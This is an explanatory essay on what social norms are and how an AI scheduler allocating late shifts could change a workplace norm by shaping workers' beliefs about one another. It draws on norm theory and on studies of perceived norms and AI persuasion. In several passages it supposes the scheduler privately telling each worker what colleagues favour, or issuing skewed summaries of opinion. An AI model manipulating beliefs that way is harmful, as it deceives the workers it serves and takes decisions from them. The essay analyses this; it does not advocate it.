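# How AI systems can change a social norm by changing the beliefs it consists of

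## What a conventional norm is, and what it means for an AI system to follow one

A social norm is an informal rule for behaviour in a particular group, such as a rule about queuing, returning favours or sharing out unpleasant work. Nobody enacts these rules, and usually nobody can say when they began. People enforce them, if at all, with praise, gossip and cold looks. Unlike most other things that people make, norms exist only in what people believe. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) illustrates this with a world in which everyone but one person has died. A broken chair would still be there, but the norms of truth-telling and reciprocity would be gone, since nobody would be left to hold the beliefs that made them up.

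An AI system that talks to many people, or makes decisions that many people see, can change what they believe, including what they believe about one another, and so can change a norm. This is awkward when its developers built it to follow that norm.

A *conventional norm* is a rule that is in force in a group partly because its members accept it and expect one another to follow it. *Acceptance* means the attitudes and expectations that together keep the rule in force. When acceptance is given as a number, that number is the share of members who approve of the rule. A rule that the longest-serving employee picks holidays first depends much more on acceptance than the ban on murder does, since most people would obey that ban whatever their neighbours did.

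### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

Two friends want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or to Fabio's. Neither cares which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they choose different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses this case to explain coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses greetings as its example. Some groups shake hands and others bow or kiss on the cheek, and any of these works so long as the group settles on one.

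The philosopher David Lewis built his book *Convention* (1969) on coordination problems, and his account is still arguably the received view. On his definition, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in some recurring situation, is a convention when:

1. all the members follow R;
2. each member expects the rest to follow it too;
3. the members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
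4. everyone wants conformity to R to be universal, provided that at least all but one conform;
5. there is another regularity, R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would want to be universal on the same proviso.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow exceptions.

Driving on the right is the standard example. A driver who expects others to keep right has good reason to keep right too, so the practice sustains itself. It doesn't have to begin with an agreement either. David Hume, whose account Lewis developed, gave the example of two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised anything. The fifth clause expresses the idea that conventions are arbitrary, meaning that some other practice would also have worked. In game theory, each of these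 practices is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. Which equilibrium people end up in depends on what they expect of one another. If each friend expects to find the other at Fabio's, both go there, regardless of the food.

Critics have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and some of their objections bear on workplace rules. Margaret Gilbert observed that a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few of them still send any. She also objected that people *ought* to follow a convention, but Lewis's definition contains no "ought". Lewis had anticipated this objection. He argued that once a convention prevails, each member knows that the others expect and want conformity and may reproach anyone who deviates, so conventions tend to become norms. Gilbert replied that this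 tendency does not make the "ought" part of the definition. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. Isolated people who think theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. More recently, Cailin O'Connor and others have treated arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which seems right for rules about work. "Longest-serving first" is less arbitrary than driving on the right because people can give reasons for it, though they can also give reasons for other rules.

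### A rule for late shifts, and Bicchieri's definition

Suppose a workplace has 100 workers and a number of late shifts each month that hardly anyone wants. It could allocate shifts by seniority, letting workers pick in order of years of service, which leaves the newest with most of the late ones. Or it could use bidding, giving every worker the same number of points each month to spend on keeping free the evenings they care about most. Long-serving workers tend to do better under seniority, and recent hires under bidding. Almost all the workers would rather live with either rule than argue about the roster every month. Suppose also that seniority is the current rule and that 70 of the 100 approve of it.

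This situation differs from Lewis's coordination problems, even those with some conflict of interest. A driver doesn't want to be the only one on the left, but a worker whose turn has come for a Friday night may well want to be the only one who calls in sick. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that deal with situations like the worker's. She calls these situations mixed-motive games, in which interests conflict although everybody could gain from cooperation.

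The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and her payoffs for it fit the late shifts well enough. Each of two workers either does their share or dodges it. If both do their share, each gets 3. If both dodge, each gets 1. If only one dodges, the dodger gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dodging gives a higher payoff whatever the other worker does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two workers who care only about these payoffs both dodge and get 1 each.

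By Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough of the group meets certain conditions, including knowing that the rule exists and which situations it covers. For example, donor organs and university places are allocated by different rules, and a seniority rule for the ordinary roster may not apply on the night after a burst pipe.

They must also have a preference for following the rule that is conditional on what they expect of others. Bicchieri contrasts this with wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter. Everyone there expects everyone else to wear one, but each person would wear a coat regardless of that expectation. To find out whether a worker's preference for seniority is conditional, one would ask what she would do if she believed her colleagues had stopped following it.

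The preference depends on an *empirical expectation*, a belief about what other people actually do. Here, workers believe that enough of their colleagues take the shifts that seniority leaves them. People mostly form such beliefs by watching one another over a long period. Sometimes they see only the consequences of compliance and can infer the wrong behavior from them. For example, a full roster on the wall looks the same whether workers follow the rule or quietly trade shifts to get around it.

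It also depends on a *normative expectation*, a belief about what other people think one ought to do. The worker believes that enough of her colleagues think she has an obligation to take her Friday. For some people this belief is enough, because they regard the demand as legitimate. Bicchieri allows a stronger condition for others, who must also believe that their colleagues want them to comply and may punish or reward them.

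This account leaves out the worker's *personal normative belief*, her own view of what ought to be done, whatever others think. She may think bidding is fairer and still turn up on Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) concludes from the psychological literature that beliefs about what others think one should do often affect behaviour where personal convictions do not. One study behind that conclusion, Warner and DeFleur (1969), found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society told them to do.

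Workers differ in how many colleagues are "enough" for them and in how many they think comply. Bicchieri therefore distinguishes between a norm existing and people following it. A norm exists if enough people would follow it given the right expectations, but people actually follow it only if enough of them have those expectations. A norm can stop operating without any change in people's values. In the encyclopedia's example, a large band of thieves moves into an honest community. After a while the original members no longer expect honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves.

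The conditional preference also has a mathematical form, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, set out. In simplified notation, a person's utility is

U = π − k × L

where π is the person's material payoff, L is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the person who commits it, and k, which is zero or more, measures how much the person cares about the norm. In the game above, a lone dodger gets 4 but costs the other worker 3, so the dodger's utility is 4 − 3k. Doing one's share when the other does too yields 3. Anyone whose k is above one third therefore prefers to do his or her share, *if* the other does. If the other dodges, and the norm binds only people whose partners comply, dodging yields 1 and doing one's share yields less than nothing. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both do their share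 and one in which both dodge, and expectations settle which of them comes about. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, and at this point Bicchieri's account meets Lewis's. She calls social norms "bundles of self-fulfilling expectations".

### Why many fairness rules fit the pattern

Bicchieri's examples include rules of fair division. A person who cuts a cake with nobody watching may be tempted by a larger slice, even though he expects others to divide equally and believes that they expect the same of him. If he still cuts equal slices, he has a preference for the rule, and on her account he would lose it if he stopped expecting others to divide equally. Similarly, she writes that nobody who expected colleagues to go by length of service would even try to ask for a salary in proportion to education. In her later chapter, Bicchieri says that people learn to share equally,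 reward merit and make allowance for need, and that they learn which of these suits which occasion. A late-shift roster could go by equality, seniority or need: the same number of late nights for everyone, first choice for the longest-serving, or exemptions for parents of small children.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that conduct in such cases follows expectations. In a 2010 experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, one player proposed how to divide $10 with another, who could reject the proposal. The proposer could offer $5 each, take $8 and leave $2, or flip a coin to choose between those two divisions. Most participants believed that most others regarded both the equal split and the coin as fair. Proposers used the coin most often when responders knew about it and could see whether it had been used. When responders could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, proposers most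 often took the $8. The same people played under each condition, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a change in their private ideas of fairness, but the conditions did change whether they could defy the other player's expectations unnoticed.

A related experiment, by Xiao and Bicchieri in the same year, tested what people do when two standards of fairness, reciprocity and equality, conflict. One player could transfer money to a second, who could then send some back. When both started with equal sums, reciprocity and equality were both reasons to send money back, and most people did. When the first player started with twice as much, equality was a reason to keep the transfer, and most people kept it. Where more than one standard could apply, participants favoured the one that suited them. One would expect senior workers to sincerely believe that seniority is fair, and recent hires to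 sincerely believe that bidding is.

The shift example relies only on the claim that this particular rule depends on acceptance. The claim that fairness is nothing more than convention is stronger and disputed.

Not everyone shares Bicchieri's analysis. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. On this view, people's own normative attitudes are part of the norm, whereas for Bicchieri expectations can sustain a norm that most people dislike. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, don't use preferences at all. On their theory, people act by completing a pattern, much as a language model writes, in answer to the question "What does a person like me do in a situation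 like this?" Leibo and colleagues object that game-theoretic accounts depend on payoffs the modeller has to put in by hand, and that small changes to those numbers can overturn the result. That is a fair objection to the sum with k above, though Bicchieri offers her definition as a rational reconstruction and agrees that much compliance is automatic. An AI system could change a norm on all three theories, but they differ about whether it might do so through approval, through expectations or through the examples from which people pick up the pattern.

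### Giving the norm to an AI system

The workplace's managers now install an AI scheduler and tell it to allocate the late shifts "fairly, by the workers' own standards". An instruction like this is a *norm target*, a goal that refers to a norm. It doesn't specify a rule such as seniority, so the system has to find out what the workers' standard is, and its developers need a measurable proxy for that standard.

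The developers might use survey ratings, asking workers to score each roster for fairness and optimizing the scheduler for a high average score. They might use human feedback, as in much of chatbot training. Workers compare pairs of rosters, the developers train a model to predict which roster people prefer, and they then train the scheduler to produce rosters that this model scores highly. Or they might train the scheduler on sanctions, counting every complaint or refused shift as a penalty. Writing the rule down would be simpler, but the written rule would go out of date when the workers changed their minds.

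Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested how well current models learn from sanctions. They placed a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting among other agents who followed a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The newcomer had 200 steps in which to watch the others, run its errands and see who got a public mark for a violation. It received a reward for the errand minus a fixed penalty for each of its violations. Afterwards the researchers counted how often it finished its errands without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, did so in 55.3% of episodes on a familiar floor plan. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. The human figure was 88.0%, which is generous because it uses the best performance seen on each norm. Allocation norms, such as the order in which people may claim seats, most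 resemble the late shifts. On those, Opus 5 reached 30.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48.5% and the human participants 67%.

These models were far better at following a norm than at discovering one. They learned mainly from their own violations and made little use of other agents' behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held a mistaken idea of the norm while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it, and dropped the idea only after it was penalised itself. A scheduler that learned this way would find out that seniority matters by giving Friday nights to the wrong people, and the whole workforce would see the mistake. In NormGym, such mistakes don't change the community, because the norm is fixed and the other agents follow scripts. Li and colleagues list both among the simplifications of their design.

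Real workers do not follow a script, so the scheduler can help to set the norm it is supposed to detect. Each roster shows 100 people how their workplace allocates late shifts, which shapes their empirical expectations. The announcement that the roster is fair by the workers' own standards gives each of them a reason to believe that the others approve, which shapes their normative expectations. If the rosters favoured bidding for some months, for whatever reason, workers might come to expect bidding, then suppose that their colleagues endorsed it, and then rate it as fair in the next survey. The ratings would be sincere and the scheduler would be doing what management had asked, but its own rosters would have helped to create the standard it was following.

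## Changing a norm versus changing opinions about it

Changing people's opinions about something usually doesn't change the thing itself. If a weather app wrongly convinced all 100 workers that it was raining, the street outside would still be dry. But if the scheduler convinces them that everybody now expects bidding, it may change the norm itself, because the workers' beliefs about the rule are part of what makes it their rule. Whether the scheduler has changed the norm or only misled people about it depends on which beliefs it changed and what a norm consists of.

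### Causing a fact and constituting it

Suppose an assembly of 100 members passes a bill by 60 votes to 40 after a good speech. The speech helped cause the majority, but the 60 votes constitute it, meaning that the majority consists of them. The bill might have passed without the speech, but it could not have had a majority without the votes. If 20 supporters change sides before the count, the majority is gone as soon as they have done so, rather than collapsing later as an effect of their decision, the way a wall collapses after an earthquake.

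Thomasson, in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), draws the same distinction by asking how one could know that one thing depends on another. We can tell that money requires some agreement about what counts as money by thinking through the idea of money, but we need evidence to learn what causes a currency to lose its value. What constitutes a thing also differs from how it began. The jurist Samuel von Pufendorf wrote in 1672 that property "proceeds from" tacit agreement, which Epstein, in *Social Ontology* (2025), reads as a theory of what property is, not of how it began. Similarly, seniority may have begun with a foreman's whim, but that would not explain what keeps it in force today.

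The scheduler's rosters cause beliefs, and the norm consists partly of those beliefs. So once the scheduler has changed enough of the right beliefs, it has changed the norm, with no further causal step needed.

Theorists disagree about how much more there is to a norm than beliefs. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* compares three theories of what sets up social facts. For Hume, it was a practice together with the belief that the practice benefits everyone. For the philosopher John Searle, it is the acceptance of certain rules. For the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart, writing about law, it was regular conformity, shared standards and active criticism of those who fall short. If Hart's theory also applies to late shifts, the norm consists partly of people working them and criticizing those who don't. An AI system that changed every worker's beliefs overnight would then leave some of the old norm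 in place, at least until the workers' behavior changed too. Others add history, as a later part of this section explains. Bicchieri, by contrast, holds that norms exist only in people's minds.

### Could all 100 workers be wrong about their own norm?

People can be mistaken about a norm even if their own beliefs make it up. A screwdriver does its job because of its shape, but a banknote does its job only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) holds that groups create such facts by accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the workplace, the longest-serving worker counts as first in line for the roster. Once a group accepts a rule, the rule can cover cases that nobody has looked at. Khalidi's *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (2015) gives Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into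 a crack in the floor and is still a ten-dollar bill. Similarly, the longest-serving worker should still pick first even if the personnel office has miscounted their years of service.

Thomasson argued that this limits how wrong or ignorant a group can be about its own institutions. Her principle, slightly simplified, is that something belongs to an institutional kind K if and only if the group collectively accepts some set of conditions as enough for being K, and the thing meets them. If the workers accept that having served longest is enough for being first in line, then by this principle whoever has served longest is first in line, and there is no further fact that the workers could have overlooked. A society that uses cowry shells as money can't be wrong about its money in the way that people were wrong when they took whales for fish, since whales are what they are however anyone classifies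 them. The society also can't be wholly ignorant about its money, because there would be no money unless it accepted some conditions for being money.

Thomasson limits the group's protection from error to the conditions it accepts as sufficient, so the workers could all wrongly suppose that nobody on a temporary contract can ever be first in line. They could also be wrong about why the rule holds. Some societies believe that God appointed their king, when their own acceptance did, and the workers might believe that labour law requires seniority. The protection belongs to the group as a whole, so any one worker can be mistaken. Outsiders, including a newly installed scheduler, have no protection and must investigate the group's institutions as they would investigate whales.

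Khalidi thinks the argument fits some social categories much better than others. He sorts them by whether the category exists only if people have attitudes towards it, and whether each instance exists only if people regard it as an instance. Neither is true of racism and recession. A society can be racist even if nobody in it has formed the concept. Both are true of prime ministers and permanent residents, since nobody holds either position unless the relevant officials think so. Only the first is true of money and war. There would be no wars unless people had the idea of war, but a border skirmish could grow into a war that nobody at the time considered one.

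On this scheme, being first in line under seniority resembles money, as the miscounted worker shows, while being a social norm is more like racism. For the norm to exist, the workers need attitudes about late shifts and about each other, but they need never have thought of themselves as following a norm. All 100 might sincerely but wrongly tell a visitor that they have no norms about the roster, only common sense, and then glare at a newcomer who picks before his turn.

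Khalidi also allows that everyone can be mistaken about a single case. Searle imagined a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz. He insisted it would still not be a war, because nobody thinks it is one. Khalidi replies that everyone could agree it was a cocktail party and be mistaken, since what happens at an event also matters to what it is. Similarly, the people at a workplace could all believe that last month's roster went by seniority when in fact the supervisor's friends got the good evenings.

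In *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2010) rejects the idea of infallible knowledge altogether, arguing that it doesn't follow from the theory of collective acceptance and that it fails even for money, the standard example. Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018), in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, set out his later objections and answer them. One objection is that if acceptance constituted money, researchers could test a hypothesis about money by inspecting their own beliefs, which is not how economics works. Guala does not object to saying that beliefs *cause* changes in institutions. In his view, money consists of actions, such as taking notes as payment, and people's expectations about those actions. Being issued by the central bank is only a convenient sign of which notes to take.

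"Longest-serving first" might be a sign of this kind too. Suppose all 100 workers give it as their rule when asked, but in practice they let parents of small children choose first and expect one another to do so. Guala would have to say that their norm favours parents and that they all describe it wrongly.

Mäkelä and colleagues accept that a whole community can have a poor theory of its institutions. They find it harder to see how everyone could be wrong about an institution and still have it, because people can't use paper as money without in some way representing it as something to pay with. They also point out that Searle described social objects as placeholders for patterns of activity, which puts him closer to Guala than their disagreement suggests. Their point about error seems about right for the roster, since the workers may all misdescribe their norm, misunderstand its origin or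 fail to notice that they have one, but they can't all lack a working sense of who goes before whom.

Each worker may know how she regards seniority and still be wrong about how the other 99 regard it. Since expectations are largely beliefs about the other 99, that error can affect the norm itself.

### A norm that exists and a norm that people follow

Bicchieri's distinction between a norm that exists and a norm that people follow shows the effect of such errors. In *The Rules We Live By*, she calls people who would follow a rule if they had the right expectations its *conditional followers*, and those among them who do have those expectations its *followers*. A norm exists if it has enough conditional followers, even if it has no followers.

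Suppose 90 of 100 workers would take the late shifts that seniority gives them, provided they believed that at least 60 colleagues were doing the same and thought they should too. Then a false rumour spreads that only 50 still do. The condition now fails for all 90, and they start calling in sick. Nobody has changed her mind about what is fair, or about what she would do in a workplace where others did their part. The seniority norm still exists, because the 90 would follow it if the condition were met, but nobody is following it now. By the end of the week, fewer than 50 workers are taking their late shifts, so a correction would have to come quickly, while the rumour is still false.

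Bicchieri gives no figure for "enough", and says that how much deviance a norm can tolerate is an empirical matter. There may be no exact number of followers at which seniority lapses, and so none for the workers to know. This is awkward for the view that a community has infallible knowledge of its own rules. That view assumes that collective attitudes fix what belongs to a social category, and *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) traces philosophers' neglect of vagueness in social life to the same assumption.

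The table applies Bicchieri's definition to four changes that a scheduler might bring about.

| What changes among the 100 workers | What happens to seniority |
|---|---|
| One worker comes to think that bidding is fairer | Norm unchanged |
| All 100 privately come to think that bidding is fairer, but each still believes that the others follow seniority and think she ought to | Norm unchanged |
| All 100 stop expecting the others to follow seniority | Norm no longer followed |
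| All 100 come to believe that the others follow bidding and think she ought to, and prefer to follow it on that condition | Norm replaced |

Changing private beliefs could still weaken the norm, since some workers comply only because they regard their colleagues' demand as legitimate. If all 100 came to think seniority unfair, many of these workers might no longer see a reason to meet the demand, and would stop being conditional followers. The norm would then depend on those who care about praise and blame. That may be enough for a late-shift roster, where everyone can see who failed to turn up, but would be a weak basis for a rule about conduct colleagues can't observe.

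Replacement may also be reversible. By the definition, the seniority norm still exists as long as enough workers would return to it if they thought the others had. An old norm can therefore continue to exist in a workplace that follows a new one.

### Pluralistic ignorance

If everyone has privately turned against seniority and it continues anyway, that is a case of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it. Bicchieri's example is the veil. A woman who dislikes wearing one sees that all the women around her wear theirs. Unless it is public knowledge that most of them dislike it too, she may conclude that they wear it out of deep religious conviction and demand the same of her. So she wears hers, which gives other women the same false evidence, and each feels that she is secretly the exception.

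People can greatly misjudge what others would do. In a study Dawes published in 1972, which Bicchieri cites, all the Oregon landlords surveyed said they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only 50% of other landlords would.

The landlords' answers had no consequences for them, and some may have wanted to appear broad-minded. The study is evidence that a whole group can be badly wrong about its own opinions, but it does not show that the supposed norm governed anyone's conduct, since all the landlords said they would rent to the couple. A norm that few people want but most obey also requires the conditional preference. If those landlords had cared enough about what their peers thought, they could all have turned unmarried couples away to meet an expectation that none of them held.

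The late shifts would work the same way. Suppose that only 15 of the 100 workers now approve of seniority, but each of them guesses that 80 do. They keep following the rule, and every completed roster looks like further proof of support. Then the managers publish an accurate survey. No one's view of fairness changes, but each worker learns that 85 of the 100 reject the rule, so hardly anyone would think less of her for ignoring it. She loses her normative expectation. Bicchieri's definition requires both that and the empirical expectation, so she no longer has a reason to follow the norm, and it ends. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports an experiment based on the same idea, in which new students discussed how people misjudge their peers' comfort with campus drinking.

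How the report reaches people should matter. A worker who reads the survey alone at home may suppose that her colleagues haven't seen it and still expect her on Friday. If the managers read it out at a meeting, everyone knows that the others have heard it too. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behaviour last longer than others because nobody can observe compliance, and that they may decay very quickly once people learn how common violations are.

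The survey shows the workers that most of them reject the seniority rule, but not which rule their colleagues will follow instead. They may quarrel over the roster, or keep to seniority for a while simply because it settles who works when. A norm of bidding would require expectations about bidding, and a scheduler that published next month's roster along with the survey would be in a good position to create them.

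### Norms as attitudes and norms as acts

Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood would describe the survey differently. For them, a norm needs a significant proportion of the group to have supportive attitudes, and those attitudes must be widely known. Gaus (2014), reviewing their book *Explaining Norms*, lists the attitudes they count, including beliefs about what one ought to do, normative expectations, reactions such as resentment, and dispositions to have any of these. Nobody can know something false, so a mistaken belief that others support a rule does not meet the knowledge requirement. If 85 workers privately reject seniority, and 15 supporters are too few to count as a significant proportion, seniority is not a norm in that workplace, even though the workers think it is. On this account, the survey corrects their mistake about whether the norm exists.

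The accounts also differ in the reverse case, where people agree without knowing it. In *Norms and Conventions* (2011), Southwood and Eriksson, who also co-wrote the book, describe a society in which an overwhelming majority privately condemn some practice, but nobody knows that the others do. They deny that this society has a norm against the practice. On their account, if 90 workers privately think that parents should get school holidays off, and each believes she is alone in this, learning the results of an accurate survey could be enough to create a norm. For Bicchieri, the survey would supply only the normative expectation, and the workers would also have to believe that people were actually giving way to parents.

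Southwood and Eriksson also deny that a norm needs compliance. They imagine that people in Moldova generally accept that one mustn't urinate in public swimming pools, and that everyone knows this is accepted, but that many do it anyway, with some guilt. They argue that the norm exists however many people break it. By Bicchieri's definition, the norm exists but isn't followed if the swimmers would stop once they believed that others had. In the version that Gaus reports, however, the swimmers already believe that others comply. If they still break the rule, knowing what others demand of them, they don't seem to have a conditional preference for following it. If they are typical, there is no norm by that definition.

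Gaus is not persuaded by the example. Brennan and his co-authors test definitions against what competent English speakers would call a norm, but Gaus sees no reason why the definition that passes that test should also best explain behaviour. He considers it more important that Bicchieri's definition has yielded surprising predictions that experiments support. That is a good argument for using her definition to forecast who will turn up on Friday. But the managers asked for rosters that are fair "by the workers' own standards", and a rule that 85 of the 100 reject is hardly their own standard, even if all of them obey it. A scheduler built on Bicchieri's definition would keep to seniority in that workplace, while one built on the rival definition would have no norm of seniority to follow.

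Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025), in *What Are Social Norms?*, object to both accounts because in both, norms consist of states of mind. They think a norm resembles a promise or a law, which exists because somebody made it, whatever the people involved think now. A group makes a norm when enough members communicate to enough others that they want something to be obligatory. They can do this in words or by nodding, complying or tutting at someone who stands on the wrong side of an escalator. They may be insincere, just as a contract binds a person who signed it with private misgivings. So seniority could be a real norm even among 85 workers who secretly reject it, if enough of them have acted as if they wanted it. In this sense history can be part of a norm, although Dietrich and Spiekermann add that people must reaffirm a norm from time to time if it is to survive.

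To show that attitudes are not enough to create a norm, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a group whose members each independently dream that everyone else expects them to do X. When they wake, they all believe it, come to expect X of others too, and act accordingly. They now have the attitudes and the conduct, but they have not communicated anything to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the group has only the illusion of a norm. They call the force that other people's attitudes exert "social pressure" and hold that it can exist without any norm.

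If a scheduler privately told each worker that her colleagues now favoured bidding, the workers would be in much the same position as the dreamers. On Bicchieri's definition, bidding would already be their norm if they believed the message, expected one another to act on it and were willing to go along. On Dietrich and Spiekermann's definition, it would not be a norm until enough workers had shown enough others that they wanted it to be obligatory. That would happen soon after they met on Monday, as they started to place bids, thank colleagues who kept to theirs and complain about those who did not.

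## How AI output changes what people expect and approve of

A scheduler that privately tells each worker what her colleagues favour influences the norm in the most direct way, because the message is about the expectations that keep the norm in force. It could also influence the norm less directly. The table lists five ways to influence the norm and the belief that each one affects first.

| What the scheduler does | Belief it reaches first |
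|---|---|
| Tells workers that most of their colleagues think shifts should go by bidding | Normative expectations |
| Places bids for absent staff on a board that everyone can see | Empirical expectations |
| Enters a standard bid for any worker who leaves the request form blank | Empirical expectations |
| Drafts the messages in which workers say what they think of the roster | The writer's personal normative belief and the readers' normative expectations |
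| Argues with workers that bidding is fairer | Personal normative beliefs |

Most research on AI influence concerns persuasion and writing assistance, and it usually measures what people privately think afterwards. Few experiments test whether AI changes what people believe about one another, and the best evidence on that comes from studies that didn't involve AI.

### Reports about what other people think

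In 2017, husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly had the final word on whether their wives took a job. That October, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). The men attended hotel sessions of about 30 people from the same part of the city, and on average they knew about half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

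Half of the men, chosen at random, next saw a chart of the true answers from their session. Every participant then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Among the men who had seen the chart, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups fell from 30.9% to 28.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

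The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later and obtained usable answers from 381. Among those who had seen the chart, 16.2% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was also higher, at 5.8% compared with 1.1%. The share whose wives were working outside the home was 9.4% compared with 7.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The corrected belief also lasted. Men who had seen the chart guessed that 56.6% of their neighbours would support women working outside the home, while the other men guessed 43.9%.

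The chart changed normative expectations without giving any evidence that other men's wives worked outside the home. Only about 8% of the participants' wives did so at the time. The chart may also have changed some men's own opinions, which the researchers did not ask about again. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the effect, because most of the men already agreed with the statement and the effect was the same size among those men alone.

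The men may have told the researchers what they thought sounded modern. To check, the team surveyed about 1,500 more men and asked half of them only *how many* statements on a list they supported, which hid their answer to any one statement. Estimated support was 80% with this method and 82% when the question was direct. But being willing to allow something is a fairly weak form of approval. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about the effects on family life.

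Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, measured perceived norms and personal attitudes separately. They surveyed 1,063 Americans five times around the June 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples the right to marry. (ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* gives the sample as more than 1,600.) After the ruling, people thought other Americans supported same-sex marriage more than they had thought before, but their own attitudes did not change. The study could not keep a control group from hearing the news, so other events that month might explain part of the shift. In an earlier experiment, Tankard and Paluck had randomly assigned people to read that a favourable ruling was likely or unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling perceived more public support for same-sex marriage, and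 their own attitudes moved too.

A later ruling complicates the idea that people take an authority's decision as a sign of what others think. Members of Paluck's laboratory describe it in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* They were following 3,000 people when a draft of the court's 2022 abortion decision leaked. Personal opinions again did not change, but participants now thought that *more* Americans supported legal abortion, even though the court was moving against it. The shift was half as large as the one after the marriage ruling. The researchers suspect that people were responding to the public reaction, which was celebration in 2015 and protest in 2022. If they are right, a scheduler's announcement that bidding is fair by the workers' own standards could backfire. If it set off loud complaints in the canteen, workers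 might conclude that support for seniority was stronger than they had thought.

According to Tankard and Paluck, people infer a norm from three things: what individuals around them do and say, summaries of what a group thinks, and signals from institutions (Association for Psychological Science, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*). An AI system can supply any of these, and its summaries may be wrong in a predictable direction. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that language models used as stand-ins for survey respondents consistently overestimate how common a subgroup's main opinion is. If 70 of the 100 workers approve of seniority, such a model might tell a recent hire who disapproves that nearly everybody approves, and she would think fewer workers share her view than actually do.

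A model might also repeat a group's mistaken belief about what its members think. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) concerns how much support people think there is, which may differ from actual support. A model that can reproduce such a perception could present it as the actual level of support. In the Riyadh sessions, that would have meant telling the men that 63% of their neighbours agreed with them.

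*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether talking to an AI system changes beliefs about others. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Each participant then spent ten minutes questioning a chatbot about environmental policy. The researchers had told the chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards the participants estimated again, and their estimates were 0.39 points closer to the truth, a moderate effect of 0.46 standard deviations. Democrats, who had thought Republicans far more hostile to green products than they are, improved by 0.71 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.22.

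The chatbots were inaccurate. The one standing in for Republicans scored 3.08 on the scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.73, and the one standing in for Democrats scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15. Democrats still learned from the Republican chatbot because their initial beliefs were even less accurate. People who know their colleagues fairly well could end up with less accurate beliefs about them after using an equally inaccurate source.

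This part of the study had no control group, so answering the questions twice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers did not check whether the improved estimates lasted, but they did follow up on how warmly people felt towards the other party. In a controlled experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by 0.46 standard deviations, but a week later the difference was 0.05 and no longer statistically significant. The Saudi men's corrected beliefs lasted for months, perhaps because a count of one's own neighbours is easier to remember and harder to dispute than the remarks of a simulated Republican.

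### Bots that people can see taking part

People form empirical expectations mostly by watching others, and AI systems increasingly act where people can see them. But it isn't obvious that a bot's behavior should affect these expectations. A worker who sees the scheduling software place bids for absent staff learns about the software, but perhaps nothing about her colleagues.

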